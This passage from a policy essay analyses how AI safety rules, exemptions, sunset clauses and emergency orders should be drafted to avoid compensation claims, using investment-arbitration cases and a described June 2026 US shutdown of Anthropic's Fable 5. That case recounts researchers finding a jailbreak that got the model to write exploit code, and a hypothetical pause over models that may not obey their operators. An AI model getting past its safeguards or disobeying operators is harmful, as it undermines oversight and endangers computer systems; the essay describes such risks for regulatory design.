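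A two-year term would cover most of a frontier model's commercial life and limit the future profits a developer can claim. But very short terms fail if the regulator cannot keep up. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that favours light regulation of AI, describes the two- or three-year exemptions that the US grants to vehicles that do not meet the usual safety standards. General Motors applied for one for a self-driving car in January 2018. The regulator took 15 months to ask for public comment and still had not made a decision when the company withdrew its request in 2020.

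### When an end date looks like a promise

A company that receives a benefit "until 31 December 2029" may conclude that nothing will change before then. How far it can rely on such a date in EU law depends largely on *Plantanol GmbH & Co. KG v Hauptzollamt Darmstadt* (2009), an EU Court of Justice ruling on German fuel tax.

From 2005 the company Plantanol sold a diesel blend, made mostly of rapeseed oil, to bus and municipal fleets around Frankfurt. The plant-oil part was due to stay exempt from German fuel tax until the end of 2009, but on 18 December 2006 parliament ended the exemption for such blends from 1 January 2007, three years early. Plantanol suspended its business in July 2007.

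The CJEU allowed such early withdrawals in principle, but left the German court to decide whether a "prudent and circumspect" business could have foreseen this one. It listed facts on both sides:

| Facts that warned the company | Facts that reassured it |
|---|---|
| The governing parties announced the change in their coalition agreement of November 2005. | A new energy tax law confirmed the 2009 date in August 2006, after those announcements. |
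| The government published a draft law in April 2006 and discussed it with the industry. | The EU rules behind the exemption had not changed. |
| The exemption law itself required a yearly check that producers were not receiving too much. | Parliament gave two weeks' notice. By the company's account, the local customs office did not know of the change in January 2007. |

Parliament confirmed the exemption's old end date in the new energy tax law of August 2006, even though the government and the governing parties had already announced that the exemption would be abolished. A government that plans to tighten an AI exemption should check that no other bill restates the existing date before the change is made.

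British courts have considered a tax exemption that had no such date. Electricity from renewable sources was exempt from the climate change levy, a tax on business energy use, until the government removed the exemption in 2015 at about three weeks' notice. Two producers argued that they could expect two years' notice. The judge found no express or inferred assurance and dismissed the claim, according to WLR Daily's *Regina (Drax Power Ltd and another) v HM Treasury and another* (2016). In an appeal over the same exemption, the court relied on *Plantanol* in holding that parliament kept a general discretion over taxes, Estates Gazette reported.

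An investor with an individual certificate can be in a much stronger position. In the late 1990s Romania offered tax and customs incentives to companies that invested in its poorest regions. The incentives in the Ştei-Nucet region were to last ten years, until 1 April 2009. Ioan and Viorel Micula, Romanian-born brothers who had become Swedish citizens, expanded their food and drink business there. Their companies received certificates entitling them to the incentives, and in return had to create jobs, accept monitoring and keep their investments in the region for twice as long as they received the benefits.

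Romania abolished almost all the incentives in February 2005, because the European Commission considered them illegal state aid and Romania wanted to join the EU. The Miculas brought an ICSID claim under the Sweden-Romania treaty and won in 2013. The tribunal's majority held that the legislation, the certificates and Romania's conduct had together created a legitimate expectation that the incentives would last until April 2009 in substantially the same form. The majority found it sufficient that Romania's conduct had reasonably given the impression of a commitment, whether or not Romania had meant to make one.

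The summary in International Law Reports' *Micula v. Romania* lists two further breaches. Romania kept the companies' obligations in force while removing nearly all their benefits, and it did not tell them in good time that the incentives would end early. *Comment on Ioan Micula and Others v. Romania* (Świątkowski, 2013) puts the damages at about €85 million plus compound interest. The European Commission then tried to stop the award from being enforced (Chevry, 2015).

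Unlike Plantanol, which relied only on a statute, the Miculas had a bargain with Romania. A country that promised data-centre operators ten years without new testing duties, gave each one a certificate and demanded jobs in return would repeat Romania's scheme. The tribunal thought Romania would probably not have attracted the investors if it had openly kept the right to cancel. A government that needs to offer investors certainty should therefore offer it on tax, where it can safely wait for the promise to expire, and leave safety duties out of the bargain.

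A promise not to regulate before a fixed date is the riskiest kind of exemption. ICLE recommends a 2004 US law as a model for AI. The law barred most safety rules for passengers on commercial spaceflights for a set period, unless a serious incident occurred, and Congress has extended that period several times, most recently to 2028. The exception lets officials respond after an accident, but an AI regulator needs to act before the first one. If Congress copied the law for AI, a developer could argue that Congress had promised not to regulate until a serious incident occurred or the period ended.

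Governments can also make an exemption depend on a factual condition. France's 2019 budget ended the tax exemption for palm oil in biofuels unless producers could show that their oil carried a low risk of displacing forests and farmland. The oil company Total objected that it had spent €300 million converting a refinery in agreement with the government. According to *French court's palm oil ruling a victory against 'fake green fuels'*, by Transport & Environment, a campaign group that welcomed the result, France's constitutional court upheld the change because of the land palm oil takes up. A treaty tribunal might have given more weight to Total's agreement with the government.

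The safest way to write an AI exemption is to set a latest end date and let the regulator end it sooner: "This exemption ends on 31 December 2029 at the latest. The regulator may end or narrow it earlier to reduce a risk of serious harm."

### Scheduled reviews

A review clause can make a date look less like a promise. In *Plantanol* the Court thought that careful businesses could have learned from the yearly check on overpayment, from the outset, that the exemption might shrink or disappear. Spain's solar decree also scheduled reviews, but it exempted existing plants from them, and investors relied on that. An AI review clause should therefore cover models already on sale and state that the regulator may change the rules between reviews.

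Reviews vary in quality. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, reports that nine US agencies reviewed more than 1,300 rules between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. But a later study of 22 agencies found that they had revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of the reviews it examined. Frazier also cites a proposal that agencies explain how they will reassess a major rule when they adopt it. This would help the regulator in a compensation dispute, because it is hard to accuse a regulator of acting arbitrarily when it tightens a rule on grounds it published in advance.

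### Restrictions that lapse

Legislatures have long used temporary laws, and by the 1770s most colonial assemblies in America had committees to report on renewing them. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that legislatures should normally prefer them for newly recognised risks, because lawmakers know more when the law comes up for renewal and can correct a mistake more easily than by repealing a permanent statute. The risks of frontier AI are newly recognised, and both ICLE and Frazier want sunset clauses in AI rules.

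Evidence is mixed on whether legislatures use the opportunity. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on employers. In 2005 it renewed the federal terrorism insurance programme but reduced the government's role. Gersen found that neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry was the norm. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), which compares several countries, the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás argues that temporary laws are compatible with legal certainty if the legislature fixes their duration and evaluates them properly.

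The main problem with a sunset clause in a safety rule is deadlock, because opponents can end the rule by blocking its renewal instead of having to win a vote to repeal it. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015) identifies the few people whose preferences matter most to renewing a law in the United States, including the President and the 60th senator. Ending a Senate debate normally takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can let a law expire even if most of Congress supports it.

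A single senator can sometimes cause a rule with an expiry date to lapse. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend federal security rules for high-risk chemical plants, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the rules lapsed. Federal inspectors could no longer enforce security plans at sites that hold materials terrorists could use. The ten-year US ban on certain assault weapons also lapsed, in 2004, but after an open political fight, so its expiry was closer to a deliberate decision.

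An approaching end date can also weaken a rule while it is still in force. Gersen warns that companies may not make costly changes if they expect a law to expire. That makes the law look less effective, and lawmakers may drop it as a result. A developer would have little incentive to rebuild its security in the last year of a temporary statute.

A lapse can also increase the compensation a state owes. Suppose an AI testing law expires because parliament is deadlocked, and a developer builds a data centre during the two years before parliament restores the law. The developer will argue that it invested when no such rule existed. Its claim would be fairly weak if parliament had debated renewal throughout, but stronger if ministers had welcomed the lapse.

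### Three ways to avoid a lapse

The simplest option is renewal by default, under which the law continues unless the legislature votes to end it. The European Commission's power to update the AI Act's compute threshold already renews every five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. An American version would need a different procedure, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one house of Congress cannot cancel executive action by its own vote. Ending the power would take a new statute, so the law would in effect be permanent, with a compulsory review. That protects safety well, but it removes most of the pressure to reconsider that people want from a sunset clause.

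A fallback standard, a simpler rule that takes effect when the main law expires, keeps some of that pressure. US farm policy has long had one. If the current farm bill lapses, some price supports eventually return to formulas from 1938 and 1949, which could push the government into buying milk far above the market price. That prospect has helped persuade Congress to pass extensions.

An AI statute could similarly fall back to stricter rules, which would give developers a reason to lobby for renewal. But if the legislature stayed deadlocked, a developer could call the stricter rules arbitrary, since no official had judged them necessary. Freezing the latest standards until the legislature acts is safer. The frozen standards would gradually become outdated, so the regulator would still need a way to respond to new dangers, if necessary by applying to a court.

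The third approach is to let only permissions and exemptions expire. The duty to hold a licence is permanent, while each licence ends after two years. The duty then stays in force even if the legislature is deadlocked, and a doubtful model stays off the market if the regulator is. Customers lose out, however, if a model disappears only because officials are late. EU pesticide law allows extensions for this reason. The approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to expire in December 2022, and the Commission extended it by a year because the safety assessment was not ready. An AI regulator could have a similar power to extend a licence once, by three months, if the model has no unresolved safety warning.

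This approach suits frontier AI best because the rules tighten automatically over time and companies know this when they invest. Unlike a sunset, it doesn't have the benefit of making elected politicians decide whether the regulator should continue to exist. A legislature that wants that benefit can put a sunset on the regulator's power to make new standards, with existing standards staying frozen in place if the power lapses.

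### Nine years or three?

Under ARI's blueprint, the whole federal regime would expire nine years after enactment unless Congress reauthorised it. Reviews of its separate functions would be staggered over its later years, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would examine each function before the regime expired.

Nine years before December 2026, OpenAI had not released its first GPT model. Supporters of short sunsets can fairly argue that nobody knows what a sensible AI law for 2036 would contain, and that an agency with nine secure years has little reason to admit mistakes. A three-year sunset would make Congress review the law three times in the same period.

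It would also create three chances of a lapse. If each renewal has a 15% chance of deadlock, the chance of at least one lapse is 39% over three renewals, against 15% for a single renewal in year nine. The extra votes may not improve the rules much either. Research on sunset laws in US states, published by the free-market Mercatus Center, finds that legislatures use the reviews mainly to bargain with agencies. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, published by the Archbridge Institute, a think tank that still favours sunsets, suggests that early reviews probably removed the weakest agencies and that later ones became routine.

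ARI's design depends less on its sunset clause than most laws would, because the regulator periodically reviews the safety standards and compute threshold before the law expires. The main reason to choose a three-year sunset is therefore political control. Nine years seems better for a safety statute, provided Congress has the staff to conduct the reviews.

The blueprint's weakness is that its standards would all disappear at once if Congress deadlocked in year nine, even though they may never fall below a safety margin already set. Freezing the standards in place would fit ARI's principle better. The government's duty to keep developers' filings confidential also has to outlast the regime, because companies will have handed over trade secrets relying on that duty.

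A nine-year term should not create much risk of compensation if Congress renews the law. A developer that built a data centre in 2034, hoping that federal oversight would end in 2036, would have invested under a statute that expressly allowed for renewal. Congress would find it harder to defend itself if members had assured the industry that the law would not be renewed.

### Settings for each kind of expiry

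The same rules can use all four kinds of end date if each has its own default. Orders against a single model need to be treated separately from the power to issue them. Under ARI's plan, these orders lapse within days unless the government goes to court. The periods in the table are suggestions for a frontier AI statute.

| What expires | Default on expiry | Review date | Wording that prevents a promise of stability |
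|---|---|---|---|
| Permission, such as a model licence | The developer stops selling or using the model, unless the regulator grants one three-month extension because its own decision is late | Six months before the end of each two-year term | "The holder has no right to renewal, and earlier renewals create none. The regulator may change the conditions during the term." |
| Exemption, such as a safe harbour | The general rule applies | Every year | "This exemption ends on [date] at the latest. The regulator may end or narrow it earlier to reduce a risk of serious harm." |
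| Restriction, such as a testing duty | The latest version stays in force until the legislature replaces or repeals it | Every two years, and after any serious incident | "A review date does not guarantee that the rules will stay the same until then. The regulator may tighten this duty at any time." |
| Emergency power, such as a power to halt training | The regulator must obtain a court order before each use | A public report every year and a vote in the legislature every three years | "The end of this power, or of an order made under it, is not a finding that any model is safe." |

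## Tightening in hours, weeks or months without acting arbitrarily

Even a clearly worded emergency power can cost the state money if officials use it badly. In several cases already described, such as those over the Mexican landfill and the Nova Scotia quarry, the state was entitled to act but lost because of how it acted.

Lawyers usually discuss such failures as a lack of due process or of proportionality. *Due process* means a fair procedure in which the company learns what officials intend to do and why, can respond, and can ask someone independent to check the result. *Proportionality* means that a measure suits its purpose, does no more harm than the purpose requires, and does not impose a burden out of all proportion to its benefit. Courts usually accept that officials with two hours cannot do everything that officials with two years can, but they are much less forgiving when officials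 skip a step they had time for.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government has already shut down a frontier model within a day. On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and the government had not objected.

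On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards. Friday then went as follows:

- In the early hours and the morning, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.
- At 1 pm, by the account of a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no details.
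- At 5:21 pm a letter arrived from the Commerce Department.
- By about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

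The instrument was an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, uses such letters to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

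According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that carry an "unacceptable risk" of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order went much further than those countries, covering Canadians and Norwegians too.

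It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought the law did not already cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user receives answers and never sees the model's inner workings. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) finds the legal framework at least plausible, partly because some answers might themselves be controlled technology.

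On 26 June Lutnick allowed some trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the department ended the controls, which had lasted 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised to expand the government's early access to future models. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. It dropped the case once access returned, so the court never ruled on this.

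### Reasons, evidence, criteria and review

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government's explanation came over the weekend, when David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found the flaw and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A later explanation like this counts for less than reasons in the order itself, because a court may suspect that officials thought of it afterwards.

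The evidence was a report by Amazon's researchers, who had prompted Fable to find a number of software flaws. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom Anthropic shared the report, thought the government's response was far out of line with its contents.

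Anthropic had an interest in minimising the finding, and its first statement mentioned only "minor vulnerabilities", not the exploit code. But the government did not publish an assessment alongside the order. Questioned in Congress in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He referred members to CAISI for the technical work, according to S&P Global (2026).

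The order contained no criteria that other developers could use to tell whether their models were next. An official told Axios that models at or above the "Mythos level" would have to go through the administration, but did not define that level. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argues that if cyber ability was the reason for the order, the government should have sent similar letters to other laboratories, because the rule of law requires officials to treat like cases alike.

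The government has a better answer to that point than the one in the letter. It may have been more concerned about the ability that the safeguards restricted than about the flaws Fable found. If Mythos could attack systems in ways no other released model could, then any gap in Fable's safeguards was more serious than the same gap in a weaker model. That would justify treating Anthropic differently, but Lutnick would have had to give this reason in writing, and CAISI would have had to provide evidence for it.

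Review was the weakest element. The U.S. Code exempts export control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public consultation and its ordinary route to judicial review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution, as Legion LegalTech tried to do, but it cannot ask a judge whether the decision was reasonable. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, issued a recommendation on fair procedure and judicial review in these cases as early as 1991.

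Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, puts the government's case well in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials think foreigners can unlock a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. Senior officials also said they had resorted to export controls only after spending hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. These are good reasons for acting on Friday evening without a hearing, but they do not explain why, over the next 18 days, the government neither published criteria nor let anyone independent examine the evidence.

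Anthropic, as a domestic company, had no treaty claim. A foreign developer treated the same way could tell a tribunal that the state had singled it out and departed without warning from three published opinions. It would also quote Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, who celebrated the order as vindicating an earlier decision to stop working with Anthropic. A tribunal might take that as a sign that officials wanted to punish the company. Damages for an 18-day shutdown would probably be modest. A developer that had called for a power to block dangerous models, as Amodei had days earlier, could complain only about how officials used it.

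Unexplained orders can also damage safety. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), warned that laboratories may become less open with the government about their models. Kessler told Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if companies ignore the administration's voluntary testing scheme. In August ARI wrote that the administration was still regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". Mayer Brown suggests a more open method, in which BIS would identify the technical features that worry it and publish them in a category of the export list reserved for new technologies.

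### Germany's three-month shutdown

Germany acted almost as fast in March 2011, and its courts did examine the result. Three days after the Fukushima disaster began, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a review of all German reactors. The federal environment ministry then asked the states, which supervise nuclear plants, to keep the oldest ones shut for three months. On 18 March the state of Hesse ordered RWE to stop one reactor at Biblis and not to restart the other, which was already down for maintenance.

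RWE challenged the order in court, and in February 2013 the Hessian Administrative Court held that it was unlawful for procedural and substantive reasons. Hesse had not given RWE a hearing, although there had been time for at least a short one between the announcement and the order. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a temporary shutdown if a plant broke its licence or might endanger people, and Hesse had not established that either was true of Biblis. It had also failed to exercise its discretion properly. In December 2013 the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal.

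Three years later the Federal Constitutional Court let parliament respond to Fukushima without new evidence about German reactors. The two rulings are consistent. A parliament can change the law because the public sees a risk differently, but officials using an existing power have to meet the conditions parliament attached to it. An AI regulator therefore can't halt one laboratory's model because of general alarm about an accident at another, unless the statute allows a halt on suspicion.

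The shutdown also shows that access to a court can protect the state's budget. EnBW and E.ON obeyed similar orders without challenging them, and later sued for about €261 million and €382 million. Regional courts in Bonn and Hanover dismissed both claims in 2016, mainly because German law denies damages to someone who could have prevented the loss by challenging the order in time. RWE, which had challenged its order, was in a better position to claim its €235 million. It dropped the suit when the government and the nuclear operators agreed who would pay for radioactive waste.

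A state that offers a quick and effective appeal can therefore argue that a company should bear its own loss if it did not appeal. The US government could not easily have made that argument in June 2026.

### Seventy-two hours, then a judge

ARI proposes an emergency order meant to keep the speed of the June letter and add the review it lacked. Only senior officials in offices named in the statute could issue one, after hearing from their technical advisers. They could halt a model's development, internal use or release; require specific safeguards; or recall a model already on sale. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

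If the government did ask, the order would stay in force during an expedited court review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm". Either side could then appeal in the normal way.

Under this procedure, the June order would have expired at 5:21 pm on Monday 15 June unless the government had gone to court. Its lawyers would have had to produce the Amazon report, and Anthropic could have shown the judge that weaker models did the same things. The government might still have won by proving that Mythos was exceptionally dangerous. It might have asked for a narrower order than a worldwide ban, because a judge would have wanted to know why Canadians and Anthropic's own engineers posed a military-intelligence risk.

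The word "imminent" may be the weakest point of the design. A regulator may have a test showing that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, but no sign that anyone is about to do so. The developer would argue that the harm was possible but not imminent. A statute could avoid this argument by allowing an order where a model "could cause severe harm before the ordinary procedure could prevent it". Under the "substantial evidence" test, American courts generally require only evidence that a reasonable mind could accept as adequate.

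Some evidence will be secret, such as an intelligence report about who has been using a jailbreak. EU law has dealt with a similar difficulty in freezing the money of people suspected of financing terrorism. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU Court of Justice accepted that the authorities need not warn suspects first, because a warning would let them move the money. But the authorities had to give their reasons as soon as possible afterwards, and had not done so. The Court annulled the measure as far as it concerned Kadi, but left the freeze in place for three months so that the authorities could correct their mistake. A court reviewing an AI order could do the same, finding fault with a regulator's procedure without immediately putting a dangerous model back on sale.

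### Pausing while the science is unsettled

When the danger is uncertain, a regulator may prefer to stop an activity for some months while scientists study it. This moratorium is easier to justify than a permanent ban because it takes less from the company, but it becomes harder to justify if nobody carries out the research.

Ontario's pause on offshore wind is the clearest example. In August 2010 Windstream signed a contract to sell power from a planned 300-megawatt wind farm, and in February 2011 the province suspended all offshore wind projects. According to National Law Review's *Windstream v. Canada*, Canada argued that researchers needed time and that the province's power agency had offered to extend the project's deadline by five years, which Windstream refused.

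According to the official summary in Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*, the tribunal agreed with Canada that adopting the moratorium because of scientific uncertainty was not itself a breach. It also rejected the claims of discrimination and expropriation. Canada lost because the research was neglected and Windstream was then left with a contract that was formally in force but impossible to perform, so the company could neither build nor treat the contract as over.

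Windstream had claimed C$475 million, or C$568.5 million according to UNCTAD's *Windstream Energy v. Canada (I)*. The tribunal valued the unbuilt project at about C$31 million and deducted a C$6 million letter of credit that the company could still recover, which left C$25.2 million. Legal costs raised the total to over C$28 million, which Ontario paid, according to The Canadian Press' *Ontario government pays $28M, interest owed to offshore wind firm after delay*. But Ontario kept the moratorium, its power agency ended the contract in 2020, and Windstream brought a second claim.

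*Chemtura v. Canada* (2010) shows what Ontario might have done. Chemtura, an American company, sold lindane, an insecticide used on canola seed. Canada's pesticide agency began a special review in 1999, concluded in 2001 that lindane put workers at risk, and then ended the company's registrations. Chemtura complained that the agency had acted in bad faith and not consulted it properly. A NAFTA tribunal dismissed the whole claim of about $79 million and ordered the company to pay half of Canada's legal costs.

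The arbitrators looked at whether the agency had made a genuine inquiry, and declined to judge whether the science was right. They took into account that many other countries were restricting lindane. At Chemtura's request, Canada had appointed an independent board of review. The board criticised parts of the agency's work, and the agency assessed lindane again. The tribunal thought this process would have cured any earlier defect. An AI regulator that pauses a model in a hurry can likewise reduce its legal risk by letting independent experts review the decision later, and by redoing its assessment if they find fault with it.

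In 2011, Quebec ended the uncertainty over drilling under the St Lawrence River by passing an act that cancelled all oil and gas exploration licences there, without compensation. Lone Pine, an American company with an interest in one of the licences, claimed about C$119 million. In *Lone Pine v. Canada* (2022), the tribunal rejected the claim, with one arbitrator dissenting in part. An environmental assessment had advised against drilling in the river's estuary, the act applied to every licence holder in the area, and nobody had promised Lone Pine that it would be able to drill.

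Quebec cancelled Lone Pine's licence altogether, which took more from the company than Ontario took from Windstream, but Quebec still won. Part of the difference is that Windstream had a contract with a guaranteed price, while Lone Pine had only permission to explore. But Quebec had also based its decision on a study and kept companies informed.

Colombia did neither consistently. Eco Oro, a Canadian company, obtained a concession in 2007 to mine gold in the Santurbán *páramo*, a high mountain wetland that supplies water to cities below. Colombia banned mining in such wetlands in 2010 but did not say exactly where this one began. It drew a boundary in 2014 and allowed some existing projects to continue. In 2016 the Constitutional Court struck down that exemption, and the mining agency then cut Eco Oro's concession area by about half. In 2017 the court ordered the government to redraw the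 boundary because it had not consulted local people properly.

The tribunal in *Eco Oro v. Colombia* held in 2021 that protecting the wetland was a legitimate use of regulatory power and not an expropriation. But a majority found that Colombia's years of delay and inconsistency breached the minimum standard of treatment. Philippe Sands dissented on this point because he did not think the conduct was bad enough to breach that standard. The treaty's environmental exception did not save Colombia from liability, even though Canada, the investor's home state, supported Colombia's reading of it.

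Eco Oro asked for $696 million, but in July 2024 the tribunal awarded it nothing because it had not proved that the breach caused a measurable loss. The company had never held the environmental licence it needed to mine. A frontier developer with a finished model and paying customers could prove its loss much more easily, so a state should not expect to avoid paying compensation in the same way.

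American takings law gives the government more room to act. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and that courts should weigh a freeze's length together with the other circumstances. It added that a freeze of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism". A twelve-month pause on a new AI model could cover most of the period in which it is ahead of its competitors, so a court that considered the economic loss might become sceptical well before a year had passed.

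If a government pauses all training runs above 10^27 FLOP because it cannot tell whether the resulting models would obey their operators, the order should last for a fixed period, such as four months. It should name the institute that will study the question, its budget and the date of its report, and state which findings would end the pause and which would extend it. If the institute needs longer, officials should make a new decision with new reasons. Officials should also tell developers with government contracts within weeks whether those contracts are suspended, extended or cancelled, because Ontario left that question open.

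Researchers may not settle the question in four months or even four years. Canada didn't have to prove beyond dispute that lindane was dangerous, so an inconclusive report does not oblige a regulator to lift a pause. But the regulator should then decide whether to replace the pause with a permanent rule, as Quebec did, instead of extending it out of habit.

### Ten years to close a power station

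A state that can wait years can also announce the stricter rule now and apply it later. The Netherlands did this in December 2019, when it banned burning coal for electricity but gave the newest plants until the end of 2029 to comply. RWE's plant at Eemshaven had opened in 2015 and Uniper's near Rotterdam in 2016, so both would have to stop burning coal after about fifteen years, though their owners had expected them to run for around forty.

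Both companies asked the Dutch courts for compensation and, as Zhu records, began separate arbitrations under the Energy Charter Treaty in 2021. RWE put its loss at about €1.4 billion. In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague dismissed the claims. It accepted that the ban interfered with the companies' property but found the interference proportionate. The court reasoned that the companies could have foreseen when they built the plants that the state might act to cut emissions, and that the changeover period gave them years to earn money from the plants and convert them to other fuels.

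The court's reasoning fits how the state treated owners who received less time. Vattenfall had to close its Hemweg plant in Amsterdam within weeks of the law's adoption, and the government paid it €52.5 million. The government also offered compensation when it capped the output of the remaining coal plants from January 2022, a cap it lifted that June because of the gas crisis. The ten-year period therefore seems to have largely served in place of compensation.

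No arbitral tribunal has tested it. Uniper dropped its arbitration as part of its rescue by the German state, and RWE withdrew after Germany's highest civil court ruled that companies from one EU country cannot arbitrate under the treaty against another. That obstacle doesn't apply to Azienda Elettrica Ticinese, a Swiss company that brought a claim in 2023 over Germany's coal law. Its case may show how a tribunal judges a long changeover period.

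A frontier model needs a much shorter transition period than a power station. The Dutch plants received ten years, about a quarter of their expected life, and the same share of a model's two-year commercial life would be six months. The comparison is crude, since developers can adapt a model in ways that engineers cannot adapt a boiler, but it suggests that a few months may be proportionate for AI where a coal plant needed years. Developers would have a stronger case for more time if a rule required new buildings, such as a more secure data centre.

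The risk continues during a changeover period. Ten more years of coal meant more emissions, but no single day was likely to be catastrophic. A model that could help someone attack a power grid might cause its worst harm on the first day of a six-month period. The regulator should therefore consider what could go wrong before the rule applies, and set interim limits if the harm would be serious. It could, for example, restrict the model to known customers at once and allow six months for the expensive security changes.

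### Matching the procedure to the speed

The periods in the table are suggestions for a frontier AI statute. If a capability trigger already covers the danger, the regulator may not need any of these steps.

| | Hours | Weeks or months | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A call and a written order the same day. The criteria for such orders are already public. | A published draft, with at least two weeks for comments | A published plan with dates for each step |
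| Evidence file | The test result or report, a note comparing the model with others on sale, and minutes of calls with the company | A summary of what is known and unknown, and a funded research plan | A full assessment of risks, costs and milder options |
| Hearing | By telephone before the order if possible, and in any case within 24 hours | Written comments and a meeting with each affected developer | Public consultation, repeated if the plan changes |
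| Scope | One model or function, and only what the company can technically separate | Every developer above a stated level | Every developer, with interim limits on the most dangerous uses |
| End date | 72 hours, unless the government applies to a court | Four months, renewable only by a new decision with new reasons | A fixed date on which the new rule applies |
| Review | A judge, who can see secret evidence | Independent experts, then the courts | The courts, and a check halfway through the changeover period |

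An emergency order does not have to be long to meet these standards. An official could write the following in less than an hour if the criteria already existed:

An emergency order could require a developer to stop giving the public access to Model Y's ability to find software flaws by 20:00 that day. If the developer could not separate this ability from the rest of the model, it would have to tell the regulator by 18:30 and suspend public access to the whole model. The order would attach the report of a tester who got past the model's safeguards that morning, without two pages that would help an attacker, which the regulator would show to the developer's security staff. It would explain that the regulator considers that Model Y meets criterion 2 of the published emergency criteria because, in the regulator's own tests, it broke into networks that no other model on sale could enter. The developer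 could answer by telephone at 19:00 that day and in writing until noon on Sunday. The order would end at 17:00 on Monday unless the regulator had asked the court to extend it, or sooner if the regulator's testers confirmed that the developer had closed the gap.

The first paragraph addresses the problem that turned a restriction on foreign users into a worldwide shutdown in June. Officials ask the company what it can separate, so they learn the order's actual effect before it applies. The third explains why the order covers this model and not its competitors, a question Commerce left open. If officials cannot write that paragraph truthfully, they should reconsider whether the model is the right target.

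Much of this work has to happen beforehand. The regulator needs testers who can check a report at short notice, published criteria, a list of officials who may sign, and a judge with the necessary security clearance on call. Kessler told Congress that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process for licence applications, in which the State, Defense and Energy departments take part. An emergency statute could be as quick as these letters and still require the other departments to give their views before the government goes to court. A department that disagreed would have three days to say so, and the judge could read its reasons.

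## A model licence tested against three tightenings, with the compensation worked out

A government may lose a claim even if its regulator follows every step of a good emergency procedure. The compensation then depends on how the arbitrators measure the investor's loss. For the same closed business, one accepted method can give about $600 million and another nearly $4 billion.

### How tribunals measure a loss

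Most older investment treaties set a compensation standard only for lawful expropriation. For breaches of the treaty, including unfair treatment, tribunals apply the rule of *full reparation*. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this rule in a 1928 judgment about a factory at Chorzów in Poland, holding that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the ...". The tribunal therefore has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the breach.

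The tribunal can then put a figure on the difference by adding up the money that the investor spent and cannot recover, known as *sunk costs*. Or it can use the *discounted cash flow* method, which estimates the income that the investor would have earned and reduces it to today's value, because money that arrives later is worth less and may never arrive. The valuer divides each year's income by (1 + rate) raised to the number of years, then adds the results. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 due in one year is worth $100 today, and so is $121 due in two years. Less often, tribunals use the price of a similar business or the value of the company's assets.

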